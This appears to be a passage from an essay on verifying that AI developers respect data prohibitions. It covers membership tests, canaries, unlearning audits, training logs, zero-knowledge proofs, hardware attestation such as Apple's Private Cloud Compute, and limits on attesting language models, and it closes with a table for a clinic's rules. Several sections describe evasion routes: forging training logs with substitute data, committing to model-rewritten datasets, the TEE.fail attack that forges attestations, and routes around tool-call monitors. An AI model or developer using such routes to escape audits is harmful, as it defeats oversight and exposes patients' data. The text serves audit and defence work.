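Checking whether a model was trained on a prohibited text usually starts with a *membership test*, which measures whether the model predicts the text suspiciously well. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024), Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that a positive result is poor evidence because nobody can calculate the test's false-positive rate, which is how often it would flag a text the model wasn't trained on. Calculating that rate would require seeing how the same model behaves when trained without the text. For a large commercial model, that means repeating a very expensive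 training run on data that outsiders don't have.

Researchers have tried to estimate the rate from texts the model cannot have seen, such as articles published after its training ended. But newer articles may be harder to predict simply because they mention newer events. Comparing a published text with unpublished drafts is also flawed. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name "Harry Potter" at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that was never trained on the books would still predict the "Harry Potter" version better, because it was trained on reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia entries about them.

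They accept three kinds of evidence. One is *extraction*, in which the model reproduces a long and distinctive passage. Another is a *watermark*, a statistical pattern hidden in the text before publication. The third is a *canary*, a random string that someone plants in the data. A publisher might add a random number to an article, and later rank that number against the others it could have chosen, by how easily the model predicts each one. If the model never trained on the article, and nothing else it read depended on the number, the real one is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. With *N* possible numbers:

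Pr(real number ranks in the top *k*) ≤ *k*/*N*

A place in the top 10 of 1,000 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 1%, and nobody has to retrain anything.

All three methods can show that a developer used the data, but none can rule it out, because a model may train on a message once and keep no measurable trace of it, or the developer may remove the canaries before training. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) describes a zero-knowledge proof that a provider has computed a membership score correctly. The proof reveals only whether the score passed a threshold. It prevents the provider from lying about the calculation, but it doesn't make the score better evidence that the data was used.

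Inspecting the model's weights doesn't show whether the developer complied either. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) considers developers who claim to have removed someone's data from a model. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes that each example in a small batch would produce. In a model with a single weight, two patients' messages that would move it by 2 and 6 have the same effect as two public texts that would move it by 3 and 5, since both pairs average 4. Different data can therefore lead to the same weights. A developer could keep the model unchanged, replace the patients' messages in the training log with matching public texts, and claim never to have used the messages. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim is that the developer ran a particular procedure.

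In practice, such forgeries are easier to detect than this suggests. Rerunning a training step on different hardware gives slightly different weights because of rounding, so a verifier has to tolerate small errors. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured these errors and found that those from existing forgeries were much larger, often by several orders of magnitude. They suspect that finding valid examples that match exactly may be computationally infeasible even for simple models, but haven't proved it. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against two known ways of forging. A detailed training log is therefore useful evidence if somebody reruns some of the steps it records.

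### Training records and zero-knowledge proofs

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) built a system that logs each step as the model trains. A recording program stores short codes computed from the data batch, the weights before the step and the weights after it. It signs each entry and links it to the previous one, so nobody can alter an entry later without breaking the chain. It also reruns a random sample of steps to check that the recorded data produces the recorded change. Anyone holding a text can then check whether it appears in the record.

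If reruns were the only safeguard and covered a share *q* of the steps, the chance of catching a trainer who cheated in *k* steps would be:

1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ

With *q* = 1%, the chance of detection is 95% for 300 dishonest steps but 1% for a single one. The system is therefore much better at detecting large-scale misuse than the misuse of one patient's message. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it almost always caught data tampering extensive enough to affect the model's behaviour. With the system, training the largest model took at most 19% longer and used at most 11% more memory.

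The guarantee depends on a recorder that the trainer cannot forge. In the practical version, the recorder is a disguised program running on the trainer's own computer, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't imitate or modify it. They claim protection against false claims of exclusion only when the verifier has both the model and the training data. A supplier that holds other customers' records may be unable to give that access. Because the record matches only exact text, a search for a patient's message would miss a paraphrase.

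Zero-knowledge proofs could let auditors check compliance without having to trust the recorder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit that uses them. The provider first publishes codes that commit it to a particular dataset and set of weights without revealing either, and proves that training on that dataset produced those weights. Auditors can later request calculations on the committed data, such as a count of the records that contain a given patient's name, and get proof that the answers are correct.

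The obstacle to proving how a large language model was trained is the time it takes. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes to prove one training step for a small image model, and large language models train for many thousands of steps. In the paper's own method, the developer instead proves how the finished model scores on test texts. The developer commits to the model's weights before the auditor picks the texts, which prevents the developer from tuning the model to the test. Proving the main operations took 41–59 seconds for models with just over a billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion, and checking the proof took under half a second.

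That proof concerns the finished model, whatever data went into it. Liang and colleagues suggest using it for membership checks, but those would have the weaknesses that Zhang and colleagues describe. The proof is more useful for preventing a developer from passing an audit with one model and deploying another.

Even a complete proof of training depends on which data the supplier commits to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that such proofs generally assume the dataset is authentic, which has to be established by other means. A supplier could have a model rewrite the patients' messages, commit to the rewritten versions and truthfully prove that it never trained on the originals.

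### Attested hardware and public software logs

Another way to check a prohibition is to prove which program is running. In *attestation*, a security chip computes a hash of the software that a computer has started and signs the hash with a key that only the chip holds. A remote user can compare the signed hash with that of a program that experts have inspected.

Apple built this into Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in June 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Much of its design is a negative specification: the servers must not keep a user's data after answering, must not give Apple's staff access to it, and must not let an attacker single out one person's requests. A request passes through these steps:

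1. Apple adds the hash of each software release to a public log that only accepts new entries. It also promises to publish the software itself within 90 days, so that researchers can examine it.
2. When a server starts, its security chip checks and measures the software. The server then presents a signed attestation, tied to an encryption key of its own.
3. The phone asks for available servers through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address. It identifies itself with a single-use token that shows it is entitled to the service but not whose it is.
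4. The phone checks each server's attestation against the public log, and encrypts the request so that only servers that pass can read it.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data. The software has no remote login and can export only log entries of types that Apple defined in advance. Each restart also discards the keys to the server's stored data.

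If Apple wrote a version of its Private Cloud Compute server software that secretly kept requests, phones would refuse to use it unless its hash was in the public log. Once the hash was there, Apple would have to publish the software or visibly break its promise to do so. The log can't prevent such a release, but it makes the release hard to hide, as long as researchers find the offending code, possibly weeks after the servers began running it. Apple gives researchers a simulated server and offers rewards of up to $1 million for finding serious flaws.

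Meta announced a similar system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, in April 2025, and Google followed in November with Private AI Compute. The three systems require users to trust different companies, because Apple and Google rely heavily on chips of their own design, while Meta's system uses protected virtual machines on AMD and Nvidia hardware.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed how that trust can fail. Their attack, TEE.fail, used equipment costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered signing keys from Intel machines, which let them forge attestations, and extracted secrets from AMD's protected virtual machines. The attack requires physical access to the server, and chip makers generally treat such attacks as out of scope. This is a problem for checking a prohibition,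 because the company that promised not to look at the data usually controls physical access to the server. Apple's servers use different chips, so the attack doesn't directly apply to them. Apple also photographs each server's components before sealing it, and has an outside observer monitor later checks.

The parts around the server can also leak information. NCC Group, a security firm that reviewed Google's system, found that timing could link a request to a user under some conditions, despite the relay. Google considered the risk low.

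A system can also fully meet its specification and still do harm. Murphy and Shrishak (2026), in *Protecting the 'Privacy' in Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, discuss Apple's abandoned plan to detect child abuse images by computing a code for each photo on the user's phone and comparing it with codes for known images. They accept that the design enhanced privacy by its own specifications. Critics objected that governments could demand searches for other things, such as political material. Murphy and Shrishak argue that designers of privacy technology too often treat powerful platforms and states as trusted parties. Attestation has the same limitation, since it shows that a server runs the published program but not whether anyone should run it.

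### When the attested program is a language model

An expert can read the published code of ordinary software to find out whether it writes to a disk, but nobody can read the billions of numbers that determine a language model's behaviour in this way. If the hash covers the weights, attestation proves which model answered a patient, but an attested model can infer that someone who takes metformin has diabetes as easily as any other model can. Proofs of individual answers have the same limit. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes *verifiable inference* as proof that a committed model produced an output from a given input. Such a proof shows where a conclusion came from but does not check its content.

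Attestation is more useful for the ordinary code around the model. It can show that a validator rejected every message with an extra field, that a monitor checked every tool call, and that the software had no way to store a conversation or any diagnosis the assistant might have inferred while choosing a slot.

It also makes test results more useful, because the clinics can confirm that they are using the model the auditor tested. The rule of three still applies to that model's behavior, and each update requires new tests. A supplier that replaces its model every month would need 3,000 new tests each time to maintain even the upper bound of 1,000 violations a day.

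What the hash covers also matters. A system prompt, a patient's stored history or a newly retrieved web page can change what a model does without changing the attested software. Once the assistant sends a booking to the scheduling system, the clinics cannot check what happens there unless that system has its own attestation.

The table applies these checks to the clinic's prohibitions.

| Prohibition | Checks that reach it | What they can miss |
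|---|---|---|
| **Excluded field** in a tool call | closed schema, with attestation that the validator ran | facts in free text or coded into permitted values |
| **Excluded field** in storage or logs | attested software that cannot store it; inspection of the logs | copies held by other programs and companies |
| **Excluded field** in a prediction model | inspection of the model's inputs; replacing the field with a constant | other fields that stand in for it |
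| **Excluded data** in training | training records with random reruns; zero-knowledge proofs of training | paraphrases, a false dataset, a forged recorder |
| **Forbidden inference**: being able to make it | tests, which can prove the ability but not its absence | abilities that the tests failed to bring out |
| **Forbidden inference**: making it silently | none that is reliable; sometimes search queries or written reasoning | most cases |
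| **Forbidden inference**: recording it | checks on outputs and stored records; attestation that nothing is stored | paraphrases and hints |
| **Forbidden inference**: acting on it | comparing decisions for patients who differ only in diagnosis | small effects and untested situations |
| **Forbidden action**, such as emailing a patient's file | a monitor on every tool call, with attestation that it ran | routes around the monitor and wrongly labelled data |
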